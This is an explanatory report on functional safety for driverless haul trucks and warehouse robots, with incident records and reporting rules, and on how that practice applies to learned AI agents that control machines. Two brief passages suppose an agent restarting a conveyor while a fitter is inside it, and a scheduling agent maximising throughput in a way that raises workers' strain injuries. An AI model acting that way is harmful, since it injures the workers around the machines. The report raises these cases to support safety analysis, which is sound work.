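# Using Mining and Industrial Automation Safety Practice for AI Agents That Control Machines

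## The machines, the learned agents and the idea of functional safety

Functional safety is the engineering discipline for protective systems that must act correctly when danger arises, such as the circuit that brakes a driverless truck when a car enters its path. It sets how reliably each protective action must work and what evidence of that reliability the builder must provide. Industry developed the discipline for machines whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance, and mines and warehouses now apply it to driverless vehicles that share ground with people. Developers have also begun to connect machines to general-purpose agents. These are AI systems, trained on data, that take open-ended instructions and choose their own steps. Anyone who installs such an agent on a machine, or assesses the installation, needs to know which parts of the older practice still apply and which depended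 on the machine being predictable.

### How a driverless truck completes a haulage cycle

In an open-pit mine, a dump truck repeats one loop for the whole shift. It drives empty to an excavator, takes a load of rock, hauls it to a crusher or a waste dump, and unloads. An autonomous haulage system runs this loop without drivers. The system includes the trucks, their map, the radio network, the dispatch software and the control room.

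The loop starts from a surveyed map. *Autonomous haulage system*, by the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu, describes how the company's FrontRunner trucks use one. Each truck's controller holds a detailed map of the haul roads, loading areas, dumps and service areas, and a central controller assigns the truck a route. High-precision satellite positioning locates the truck on the map. Hitachi, a rival manufacturer, adds an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and software that keeps the truck on its planned path.

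*Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization*, by Hamada and Saito, describes how Hitachi adapted a method from the railways to keep two trucks from occupying the same stretch of road. The control system divides each route into sections and permits only one truck at a time on each. Near the end of its section, a truck requests the next one by radio, and the system withholds permission if another truck already has that section. Because trucks need the radio only at these points, Hamada and Saito estimate that a mine can run about 1.7 times as many vehicles as it could with frequent position updates. When they wrote the paper, the system was a prototype with three real trucks and a set of simulated ones at an Australian coal mine.

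Excavators, bulldozers, graders, water carts and light vehicles still have human drivers, who may turn anywhere, so the system cannot fix their routes in advance. In Hitachi's design, each of these vehicles has a screen showing the sections already allocated to driverless trucks. The control system also keeps a buffer area in front of the vehicle. When the buffer overlaps a truck's section, the screen displays a warning and the truck receives a command to slow down or stop. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) calls the path reserved ahead of a truck its "permission line", a term common on Australian sites.

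At the loading point, the excavator operator marks the loading position on a touch-screen, signals the truck to move in, and releases it once it is full. Sensors detect obstacles that the map and the reservations don't cover. Komatsu uses radar and laser to detect other vehicles and slow or stop the truck, while Caterpillar relies mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Komatsu says one controller per shift can supervise an entire fleet from a control room thousands of kilometres away, whereas a single conventional truck needs five drivers to run around the clock.

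NSW Resources' *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, a guideline from the mining regulator of New South Wales, takes two definitions from the international standard for these machines. An autonomous operating zone (autonomous zone) is a designated area in which machines may run without drivers. In autonomous mode, a machine performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without operator interaction, although an operator may still supply a destination. The only instructions a haul truck can receive are therefore a route, a loading spot, and a command to go or stop.

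### The size of the fleet

Until recently, most driverless haul trucks worked in Australia. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues put the world total for 2022 at 1,070 trucks, 706 of them in Australia. The best count for 2026 is in *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) by GlobalData, a market research firm that tracks the trucks mine by mine. Mining Technology, a trade publication, reported GlobalData's figures for 2024 and 2025.

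| Date | World | China | Australia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | not given | 706 | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 | Mining Technology |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 | Mining Technology |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | not given | GlobalData |

The 2026 figure overstates the number of trucks running without drivers because it includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have drivers. For China, though, it is probably too low. People's Daily (2026) gave an admittedly incomplete count of more than 4,000 driverless mine trucks at work in China by the end of 2025. The suppliers' own totals are higher still. Skillings, a mining magazine, reports more than 3,500 trucks for the Chinese firm EACON. Its competitor CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 sites, mostly in China, according to *Autonomous vehicles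 may become mainstream in mines before they do* (Nordqvist, 2026). The following month, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) gave a higher figure for cumulative shipments. Together, the two companies' totals would exceed GlobalData's number for China, even after some allowance for exports and for trucks delivered but not yet working.

An estimate of around 6,000 trucks is reasonable for mid-2026, though it could be some way off. These trucks remain a small part of the industry. Mining Technology put autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines together at 4.2% of the world's mine trucks, surface drills and underground loaders. The shift in geography may matter more to a safety reviewer than the total. The incident summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed come from Western Australia, but about two thirds of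 the trucks in GlobalData's count are now in China, where they often have different suppliers and sensors.

### Warehouse machines

Warehouses have a wider range of driverless machines, which differ mainly in how freely they can move. An automated guided vehicle follows a fixed route marked by a wire in the floor, a magnetic strip or reflectors. If a pallet blocks the way, the vehicle stops and waits. An autonomous mobile robot has a map of the building, works out its position from lidar or cameras, and can plan a path around the pallet. Both commonly carry a laser scanner that stops them when a person comes too close.

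Grid systems instead keep people out of the robots' area. In one common design, small robots run on rails on top of a dense block of stacked bins, lift out the bin needed for an order and bring it to a port at the edge, where a worker picks the goods. In another, flat robots drive under shelving units and carry them across a marked floor to the worker. In both designs, a fence surrounds the robots' area and opening a gate stops the machines inside, so the robots have little need to distinguish people from boxes.

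Standards writers do not distinguish very sharply between guided vehicles and mobile robots. *Industrial trucks* (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives both as examples of a "driverless industrial truck". Some of the decision-making can also happen off the robot. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes an architecture in which a cloud platform receives transport requests and computes the schedule and motion plans, with some autonomy on board where the task needs it. A reviewer of such a site has to look at the server and the network as well as the vehicle.

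### Which parts are programmed and which are learned

In 2026, the commercial systems are mostly programmed and use machine learning mainly for perception. Route assignment, traffic permissions, path following and braking generally follow rules that engineers wrote and can read.

Dispatch is a good example because it seems an obvious use for machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025) proposes a system that learns by trial and error which truck to send to which shovel. The paper also reports that fixed strategies dominate in working mines, where planners divide truck capacity among the shovels in proportion to their production rates and tie each truck to one shovel and one dump.

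Perception is harder to write down as rules. A radar or lidar system can stop a truck for any sufficiently large solid object without recognising what it is. A system that relies more on cameras has to recognise objects in images, which usually takes a trained neural network. Zhang reports that EACON's trucks perceive mainly through cameras, combined with other sensors, so the move towards learned components is probably furthest along in the fleets that are growing fastest. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of the standard for autonomous mining machines, already had a separate chapter on perception. The errors it lists are missed or late detection, detection of an object that is not there, a wrong location and a wrong classification.

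The next step would be end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues are adapting Autoware, an open-source self-driving platform, to large dump trucks on building sites (*Autoware in Construction*, 2026). Their system still has separate modules for sensing, mapping, localisation, perception, planning and control. Most of their current work is on lidar perception in dust and on rough ground, and end-to-end driving is still on their roadmap. Warehouses look broadly similar, except that robot arms that pick mixed goods out of bins rely more on training, because nobody can list every object and grip beforehand.

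### General-purpose agents in control of a machine

A general-purpose agent can take control of a machine in two ways, and they put the learned part in different places.

One kind of learned agent is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the cycle in which it operates. The model receives the instruction and the latest observations and outputs an action, such as a small displacement of the gripper. A conventional controller converts the action into motor commands. The robot moves, the scene changes, and new images go back into the model. The model gets much of its general knowledge from pretraining on images and text, and it learns to connect that knowledge to movement from demonstrations on robots.

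Nobody writes a route or a list of permitted movements for a VLA. Its errors can also be difficult to trace, because the same failure can have several possible causes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot is told to find a cup, wash it and put it away, but its gripper closes without securing the cup. The robot could have missed because its position estimate was out of date, its grip was unsuitable, or it moved too late while the model was computing.

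The other form is a language-model agent that sends commands to equipment through software but never computes a movement itself. Gao and colleagues describe language models that select among skills a robot can already execute, and the same arrangement works for a conveyor, a pump or a truck fleet. The plant's software offers a set of commands, such as starting a conveyor or sending a truck to another shovel. The agent reads the status data, issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Programmable logic controllers (the rugged industrial computers that run most plant machinery) carry out each command as if a person had entered it.

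In the haulage system, a VLA takes the place of the driver, and a language-model agent takes the place of the dispatcher or the control-room operator. A VLA can move the machine too fast, too far or with too much force, and a separate device can measure all three. A language-model agent can issue a command that is valid in every measurable respect but still wrong, such as restarting a conveyor while a fitter is working inside it. A system can also use both, with a language model planning the job and a VLA carrying it out.

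Unlike the programmed haul truck, an agent with memory may also act differently from one month to the next under the same version number. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent's memory can keep records and skills for later use without any change to the model's parameters. The truck's behaviour changes when someone installs new software, a new map or new settings, and a site can log each of those events.

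### Functional safety, explained on a press

The vocabulary of functional safety is easier to learn on a simpler machine, such as a power press. An operator places a sheet of metal in the press by hand, and the press drives a heavy slide down onto the sheet to cut or shape it. A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening. If a hand breaks a beam on the downstroke, the press stops.

The hazard is the closing gap between slide and die, which can crush or sever a hand. The safety function is the specified protective action, which is to stop the slide before a hand could reach the die if anything interrupts the beams during the downstroke. The safe state is the condition the function brings the machine to, which here means that the slide is stationary, the clutch is released and the brake is on.

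The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the standards body for electrical technology, defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. A fixed steel guard could protect the same hand, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to inputs. In the IEC's (2004) example of an electric motor, a sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety. The IEC gives inherently safe design priority over protective functions, since a barrier does not have to detect anything or react in time.

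IEC's requirement has two parts. The first states what the function does, and engineers derive it from a hazard analysis. The second states how likely the function must be to work when needed, which IEC calls safety integrity and derives from the severity of the injury and how often people are exposed. Both parts apply to the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic and wiring to the brake, and to any critical action by a human operator. A perfect light curtain connected to a worn brake does not meet the requirement. On a mine, the requirement also covers the water-cart driver's screen if the safety of the crossing depends on the driver reading it.

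OSHA's *Presence Sensing Devices*, guidance from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, shows how much a working safety function takes for granted about its machine. The rules forbid light curtains on presses with a full-revolution clutch, because such a press cannot stop partway through a stroke. The function would detect the hand and have no safe state to reach. The curtain must also stand far enough from the die. The US formula multiplies the stopping time of the press by a hand speed of 63 inches per second:

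minimum distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time

A press that takes 0.2 seconds to stop therefore needs its curtain at least 12.6 inches (32 cm) away. If the brake wears and the stopping time doubles, the required distance doubles too, and a curtain left in its original position is too close to protect anyone fully.

Two kinds of failure can defeat the function. A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a light sensor stops working. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but engineers can measure the failure rate across many parts. OSHA's rules require that after such a fault the press can still stop when needed, cannot begin another stroke until someone has corrected the fault, and indicates the fault.

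A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design or software, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. OSHA permits "muting", which automatically switches off the curtain during the part of the cycle when the gap is too small for a finger or the slide is rising. If an engineer sets the muting point too high, every part works as designed, but every press with that setting is dangerous at the same point in each stroke. Duplicate hardware protects well against random failures but poorly against a shared mistake. A second, identical curtain would not help here, because the same setting would mute it too.

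The distinction matters for learned controllers because most of their errors are systematic. A network that fails to recognise a dust-covered vehicle has no broken part, and an identical network in the next truck is likely to miss the same vehicle. IEC had already acknowledged in 2004 that programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to identify every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. Engineers have made up for this with a written specification, code they can check against it, and a disciplined development process. A learned controller also has code and a development process, but its behaviour comes from numerical weights that nobody can check line by line against a specification.

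Mining regulators have adopted the same vocabulary. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice for mine operators and suppliers, recommends that a risk assessment determine the performance each safety function needs. It also recommends that the system shut down to a safe condition when parts of it fail. A haul truck's safe condition is usually standstill.

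### The main standards

Six standards come up again and again in this field.

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and it grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.
- ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machinery control systems and uses a parallel scale, the performance level (PL), from a to e.
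- IEC 62061 also covers the control systems of machinery but grades them by SIL; IEC (2026) published the current consolidated edition in March.
- ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous mining and earth-moving machines together with their supporting systems and infrastructure; ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) is the current edition, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024.
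- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including guided vehicles and mobile robots, and ISO issued the present edition in 2023.
- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in its first part and their applications in its second, both of which ISO revised in 2025.

The current, second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC catalogue entry, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A project that starts now may well have to satisfy both editions during its life.

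The boundaries between these documents follow the older types of machine, but a general-purpose agent may well control a machine that falls under more than one of them, such as a robot arm on a mobile base. The first part of ISO 10218 excludes hazards that arise from the mobility of an arm fixed to a driverless truck (ISO, 2025), so the builder has to use ISO 3691-4 for the base. If a single VLA moves both the arm and the base, the builder has to apply both standards to one learned controller.

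## What the incident records of mines and warehouses show

Driverless haul trucks appear to have injured very few people, mainly because they carry no driver, and drivers were most of the people hurt in manned haul trucks. Driverless trucks still slide on wet roads, stop abruptly and hit other machines. In warehouses, robots seldom strike anyone, but several analyses have found more strain injuries at the sites that use them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programmed machines, and all of it depends on what employers are required to record.

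### One mine's change to driverless trucks

The most detailed study of a single site is *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022). It examines the incident database of a Western Australian mine for the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the mine changed from manned to driverless trucks. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) identifies the mine as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore operation. The database had no useful categories, so the lead researcher on the 2022 study read and coded 1,223 reports by hand. Of these, 998 involved a haul truck, 566 manned and 432 driverless.

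In one study, manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks had 866, a difference of about 10%. Yet Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, in a University of Queensland white paper, cite the same study as evidence that the mine's incident rate fell by more than 90%.

The 10% figure compares the two kinds of truck over the whole period. The 90% figure is the fall in the incident rate for the whole site, with both kinds of truck together, from 589 per million hours in 2014 to 51 in 2018. Both could be true if the early driverless trucks had many incidents and the later ones had few. This fits Mining Technology's report that Jimblebar has run only driverless trucks since November 2017, partway through the last year of the study.

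The published numbers are still inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues give yearly site rates of 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but an overall rate of 921 for the same years. An average cannot exceed its highest input, so the yearly and overall rates must use different counts of hours or incidents. The paper does not explain the difference. Almost all of the fall came in the final year, from 540 to 51. Completing the changeover might explain this drop, but so might a change in how the mine counted hours or recorded incidents. The 90% figure is therefore too uncertain to use in a safety case.

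The rates of 968 for manned trucks and 866 for driverless trucks are at least consistent with the overall rate of 921. Dividing the incident counts by these rates gives about 585,000 hours for manned trucks and 499,000 for driverless trucks. If incidents happen independently, counts of this size give a 95% range for the driverless rate from about 21% below the manned rate to 1% above it, so the total number of incidents is weak evidence that either kind of truck was better.

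The kinds of incident differ far more than the totals. The rates in this table use the hours implied by the paper's own figures.

| Recorded by Pascoe and colleagues | Manned: number | Manned: per million hours | Driverless: number | Driverless: per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All haul-truck incidents | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
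| Road conditions as the hazard | 32 | 55 | 116 | 233 |

Back, shoulder and neck injuries were the largest group of incidents involving manned trucks. Drivers sat for long periods, travelled over rough roads and were jolted whenever an excavator dropped a heavy load into the tray. All three people injured around driverless trucks were servicing them. One hurt a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, another was hurt during a test when the truck's retarder (a device that slows it on descents) engaged suddenly, and the third, a technician, put a hand into a spinning lidar unit that looked stationary.

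Before automation at Jimblebar, drivers had failed to give way to another vehicle 74 times. The permission system reduced such breaches between haul trucks to zero.

The driverless total probably includes many events that went unrecorded when people drove, which would explain why the totals are so close. Three quarters of the driverless incidents belong to two categories. In 190 cases a truck left its assigned lane, and in 135 it detected a possible collision with another machine. A driverless truck's control system can compare its position with an exact lane and log every emergency response. A human driver who drifts half a metre or brakes for a grader is unlikely to file a report.

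Another recording habit had the opposite effect. Pascoe and colleagues at first couldn't find some haul-truck incidents they knew about, because they had searched only for health and safety events. The mine had filed a significant share of its driverless incidents under "financial" impact. With nobody in the cab, a damaged truck may look like a cost rather than a safety matter. A company that counts only events labelled as safety incidents would therefore make its driverless fleet look safer than it is.

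### Vehicles in the truck's path and wet roads

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with driverless haul trucks, reported to the regulator in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle entered the path reserved for a truck and the truck braked. Seven of these incidents ended in a collision, including one with a water cart. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the water cart's driver did not know the truck's assigned path. In another ten summaries, a truck lost traction on a road wet from rain or from the water carts that keep the dust down.

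In the same summaries, Haight and Burgess-Limerick count ten more incidents that began with a mechanical or electrical fault. Some had little to do with automation. In one, lightning struck a truck and burst a tyre, damaging the cab. They suggest that automation may have prevented a serious injury.

At Jimblebar, road conditions were the most common hazard for driverless trucks, ahead of encounters with the machines that clean up around excavators. In the regulator's summaries, the order is reversed. Mines reported only events they judged potentially serious, and a slide on an empty road may often have seemed too minor. That would make encounters with manned vehicles a larger share of the reports.

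A driver can do safety work that nobody has written down. On a wet road, for example, a driver notices the rain, slows down and warns the others by radio. The driverless trucks in the study by Pascoe and colleagues could not detect a wet surface. They had traction control, which reacts once the wheels slip, and they obeyed lower speed limits if someone entered them in the system. Per hour driven, road conditions featured in about four times as many driverless incidents as manned ones. Better recording of lane departures probably explains some of that gap, but Pascoe and colleagues also describe new causes of slides. A truck that lost its network connection stopped at once and could slide out of its lane. In the early period, a truck travelling at 60 km/h braked immediately when it reached a 20 km/h zone. Trucks also braked hard for objects they could not identify, such as another vehicle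 or a tumbleweed.

A July 2017 summary quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick describes an empty truck that was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. The truck braked to 9 km/h while still in its lane, then crossed the edge of its programmed path. This triggered the strongest braking response, and the truck slid sideways into a windrow, the bank of earth along the road. The event took nine seconds. The initial investigation identified overwatering of the ramp as the cause, and an engineering analysis found that the truck had operated as designed.

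Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question whether emergency braking was the best response to a slide. Standstill is the safe state for a haul truck, but braking to a stop on a slippery ramp can make the truck harder to control. This is a systematic failure, shared by every truck with the same design. A learned component might help, since a camera-based system could in principle recognise a wet road before the wheels slip. Its training data would need to include enough examples of wet roads, and someone would have to test what the system does when it misjudges one.

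The best-known case happened at Jimblebar in March 2019. During heavy rain, an empty truck slid out of its lane and into the path of a loaded one. According to Mining Technology, the loaded truck was moving at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h. No workers were present and nobody was hurt. Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mine safety, said that BHP had not limited the trucks' speed after the unexpected rain. His department issued the mine an improvement notice. The department's 2015 code of practice gave no specific guidance on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather.

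Jimblebar had faced this hazard before. By mid-2018, its database held the 116 road-condition incidents that Pascoe and colleagues later counted. Protection against a wet road depended on a person noticing the rain and entering a speed limit, and on this occasion nobody did so in time. In February 2020, after rain at an open-pit mine in the state, another driverless truck ran into the back of one ahead of it on a ramp.

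These collisions involved only driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point to a more dangerous combination, in which a truck loses traction just as a manned vehicle crosses in front of it. In one of their 53 cases, which resembles the second part of that scenario, a light-vehicle driver passed less than ten metres from a braking truck, perhaps trusting it to stop.

### The Escondida accidents

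A 2025 dispute in Chile shows how hard it is to establish even basic facts without a public investigation. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* that a workers' union at BHP's Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, said a driverless truck had collided with a shovel on 25 August and another had overturned the week before. The union reported no injuries but argued that the accidents showed a "huge risk" to workers. In July, BHP had announced the full introduction of 33 driverless trucks and eight drills in one part of the mine.

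BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March. It said the collision with the shovel had exposed nobody to danger and was still under internal investigation. BHP also said it had trained more than 4,800 workers and had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the open pit. Patricio Tapia, the head of the union, disagreed that exposure had been eliminated. He said workers no longer operate the trucks but still do other work in the area, such as maintaining the roads.

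Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The union has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract negotiations, while BHP had just completed a five-year project. They agree that a truck hit a shovel, and BHP's reply about the date suggests that it accepts the other accident too. They still disagree about when that accident happened and whether anyone was at risk. Tapia's description of the work matches the Western Australian record, in which the people most likely to meet a driverless truck are those who maintain the roads, clean up spilled rock or drive through the area for another reason.

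### Whether a driverless haul truck has killed anyone

No publicly documented death seems to have been attributed to a haul truck in autonomous mode, but the question is not settled. Open Autonomy, an industry website, makes the broader claim that no lost-time injury has been attributed to autonomous trucks, which is hard to check. People do get injured around these machines, as the three technicians at Jimblebar were, whether or not any of them missed work.

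The US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Fatality Alert* (2026) reports that a miner died on 6 July 2026 when the haul truck he was operating collided with another haul truck. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) describes a collision between a light vehicle and a haul truck that killed a worker at the Peak Downs mine on 24 July. These early notices do not establish whether the other haul truck in the first collision, or the haul truck at Peak Downs, had a driver. Any claim that driverless haulage has never killed a person would need to be checked against the final investigation reports.

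Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident information internationally but obtained detailed descriptions only from Australia. Most of the trucks now operate in China, where a lack of known deaths may partly reflect a lack of published reports.

Even a perfect record would prove less than it seems to. Suppose that 1,000 trucks, roughly the size of Australia's fleet in 2025, each work 6,000 hours a year. Five years without a death would give 30 million truck hours. When an event has never occurred, statisticians estimate the highest rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the hours observed:

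3 ÷ 30,000,000 hours = 1 death per 10 million truck hours

At that rate, the same fleet would still average about one death every 20 months. The calculation also assumes that the trucks, their software and the people around them stayed much the same throughout the five years. For an agent whose model or memory changes every few months, the count would arguably have to restart after each significant change.

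### Warehouse robots that strike people

Contact between robots and warehouse workers is rare in the official record, though the injuries can be serious. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched the severe-injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. They found 77 accidents involving robots across all industries. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of these and 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23 and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

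Robot arms and mobile robots injure people differently because they move differently. An arm can trap a hand against a workpiece or strike someone who has stepped inside its reach. A mobile robot is usually low and heavy, so it hits or runs over the lower leg. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. People who repair or clear a robot work inside the fence that protects everyone else. The maintenance procedure for an arm under learned control is therefore at least as important as the arm's behaviour in normal production.

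Both studies depend on someone having described the machine as a robot. If an employer called a guided vehicle a "conveyor cart", a search for robots might miss the report. The 77 accidents are a minimum, because the federal dataset also leaves out most workplaces in states that run their own safety programmes, including California, which has many large warehouses.

### Strain injuries and the pace of work

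Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone. In a conventional warehouse, a worker walks between shelves to collect goods. Where robots bring the shelves instead, the worker stands at one station for most of the shift and uses the time once spent walking to pick more items, repeating the same reaching, bending and twisting movements more often.

Most of the warehouse evidence comes from Amazon, which runs warehouses with and without robots and has to submit injury totals to OSHA. Reveal, an investigative news organisation, obtained internal records for 150 Amazon warehouses and reported in 2020 that serious injuries were about 50% more common at the robotic sites between 2016 and 2019. Amazon, however, said that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries per hour worked than its other sites.

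Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, offer an explanation for at least part of this conflict. They compared injuries at robotic and conventional Amazon fulfilment centres by severity. Severe injuries were about 40% lower at the robotic sites, while less severe injuries were about 77% higher. In the online forum posts they also studied, workers at robotic sites described more repetitive work and higher picking targets. They attribute the injury pattern to robots taking over some of the dangerous tasks and leaving people with faster, more monotonous ones.

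Different definitions probably account for some of the disagreement with Reveal. Reveal's "serious" injuries included cases where the worker stayed on the job with restricted or lighter duties. A strained shoulder that puts someone on light duty would count as serious under that definition, but might count as less severe under a stricter one. The definitions don't explain Amazon's lower rate of recordable injuries, which covers both serious and less severe cases. The company may have improved its robotic sites by 2022, or the two sets of buildings may have differed in other ways. Many of Amazon's conventional sites handle large, heavy goods that its shelf-carrying robots cannot move, so their workers face different lifting risks.

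Amazon's critics attribute the injuries mainly to the speed of the work. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, calculated from OSHA data that Amazon had 6.8 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2021, compared with 3.3 at other US warehouses. The Amazon figure covers all of the company's warehouses, so it does not isolate the effect of robots. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee reported that Amazon's own studies had linked the pace of work to injuries and that the company had rejected changes its teams had proposed. Amazon disputed this and said a later internal review had found the earlier analysis unsound.

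There is fairly good evidence that strain injuries rose, though it comes from one company and the size of the rise is uncertain. Machine-safety assessments can easily overlook the pace of work that robots set. A laser scanner stops a robot before it hits a worker's leg, but it doesn't limit how many shelves arrive at that worker's station in an hour. If a learned agent schedules the robots to maximize throughput, it could raise the rate of strain injuries while every robot stays within its speed and distance limits.

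### The fire at Ocado

In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. Workers left the building and the fire brigade put the fire out. Ocado said the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but it had to cancel orders while the site was closed. In 2019, an electrical fault in a robot's charging unit had led to a fire that destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover.

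The collision at Erith happened inside the fence, where no worker should have been, but the fire could have reached people outside it. The fire hardly appears in injury statistics. A hazard analysis that treats a collision between two unoccupied machines as only property damage would miss the risk of such a fire injuring people.

### What employers have to report

Reporting rules determine which of these events people outside the company can learn from. The most important difference between the rules is whether a company must report because a person was harmed or because of how a machine behaved.

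The Canadian province of British Columbia requires mines to report uncommanded movement of autonomous equipment, even if nobody was hurt or nearby, and publishes summaries of reported incidents every week. This helps in spotting a systematic failure, because other mines can learn of an unexpected movement before the same conditions recur with a person in front of the machine.

Western Australia has relied more on judging how serious an event could have been. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Reportable incidents* says that mines notify the regulator of collisions, rollovers and uncontrolled movements that could cause death or serious injury. The regulator has published short summaries, including the 53 on haul trucks, and longer reports on selected events. One longer report, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, describes two trucks that moved as operators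 tried to board them after a communications failure. That event did not have to injure anyone to be made public. The weakness of this approach is that a mine may judge a slide by an empty truck to be minor even if the same slide would have been deadly five minutes later.

In the United States, MSHA's rules require mines to give immediate notice of twelve kinds of accident, including deaths, injuries that could be fatal, serious fires, explosions and roof falls. A collision between two unoccupied trucks does not require immediate notice unless it leads to one of the listed accidents. Mines must also report injuries that need more than first aid, but a machine can malfunction badly without causing one.

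Haight and Burgess-Limerick used a text search of 91,957 US MSHA records from 2010 to 2020 to identify 2,018 that involved machines, of which 76 seemed to mention automation. They read those 76 and found that none concerned automated mining equipment. The records involved things such as automatic doors, conveyors and a self-darkening welding shield. The US had few driverless trucks in that period, so few relevant records were likely. But the result cannot show that driverless mining equipment there had no collisions or near misses.

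Reporting rules for US warehouses focus even more on harm. OSHA requires employers to report a work-related death within eight hours and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Many employers must also submit annual injury totals. Neither requirement covers a robot that drives through a stop line but misses a worker. The annual totals usually include a strained back, but they don't record whether a robot set the pace of the job.

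MSHA's and OSHA's standard forms also have no fields for whether a learned model was controlling the machine, which version it was, or what instruction it had received. An accident with a robot arm controlled by a VLA would look the same in the data as one with a conventional arm, unless the employer happened to mention the difference. The US road-safety regulator requires crash reports for automated driving systems, but its order covers public roads, not mines or warehouses.

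British Columbia's rule is a better starting point, though its term "uncommanded movement" could cause trouble when applied to AI agents. The term is fairly clear for a programmed truck, which should move only when the dispatch system or an operator has told it to. But if someone asks a general-purpose agent to tidy a work area and it swings an arm towards a person, its own software commanded the movement, although no human asked for it. The same is true if a language-model agent restarts the wrong conveyor. A rule for such systems would need to cover movement that no person intended or that the site had not approved for the task.

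### Hours, sites and missing reports

Mining companies report larger safety gains than Pascoe and colleagues found in their overall totals. Figures that Haight and Burgess-Limerick obtained from Rio Tinto show 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites, compared with 2.76 at its manned sites. BHP reported 75% fewer collisions at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks. AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities* quotes a BHP executive who said near misses with fatal potential fell by 90% where the company had automated trucks at Jimblebar and Newman. These figures cover collisions and near misses, not every lane departure, and they agree with the lower rate of contact with other machines in Jimblebar's own database. A real reduction in collisions is likely, but its size is much less certain.

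One problem with rates per truck hour is that they measure how long the machine worked, while the risk to people depends on how often someone was near it. A driverless truck that hauls along an empty road all night adds many safe hours and lowers the rate, even if each meeting with a water cart is as dangerous as before. A better measure would be the hours in which a person and a driverless truck shared a road, or the number of times they crossed paths. The control system probably holds this data, since it tracks both the person and the truck. OSHA calculates warehouse injury rates per 200,000 hours worked by employees, equal to 100 full-time workers for a year, so comparing them with rates per million truck hours doesn't show which machine is safer.

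Companies also choose where to automate. A new mine with wide roads, good radio coverage and a large fleet is a natural candidate, but it might have had fewer collisions even with human drivers. Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are mostly in Australia, so its tenfold difference is partly a comparison between countries. Haight and Burgess-Limerick raise this possibility themselves. Before-and-after studies at one mine avoid this problem, but the site changes in other ways at the same time. BHP reported a 65% fall in events with fatal potential across its Western Australian iron ore business between 2018 and 2022. It credited automation with only part of the fall, and it was also adding anti-collision technology to other vehicles.

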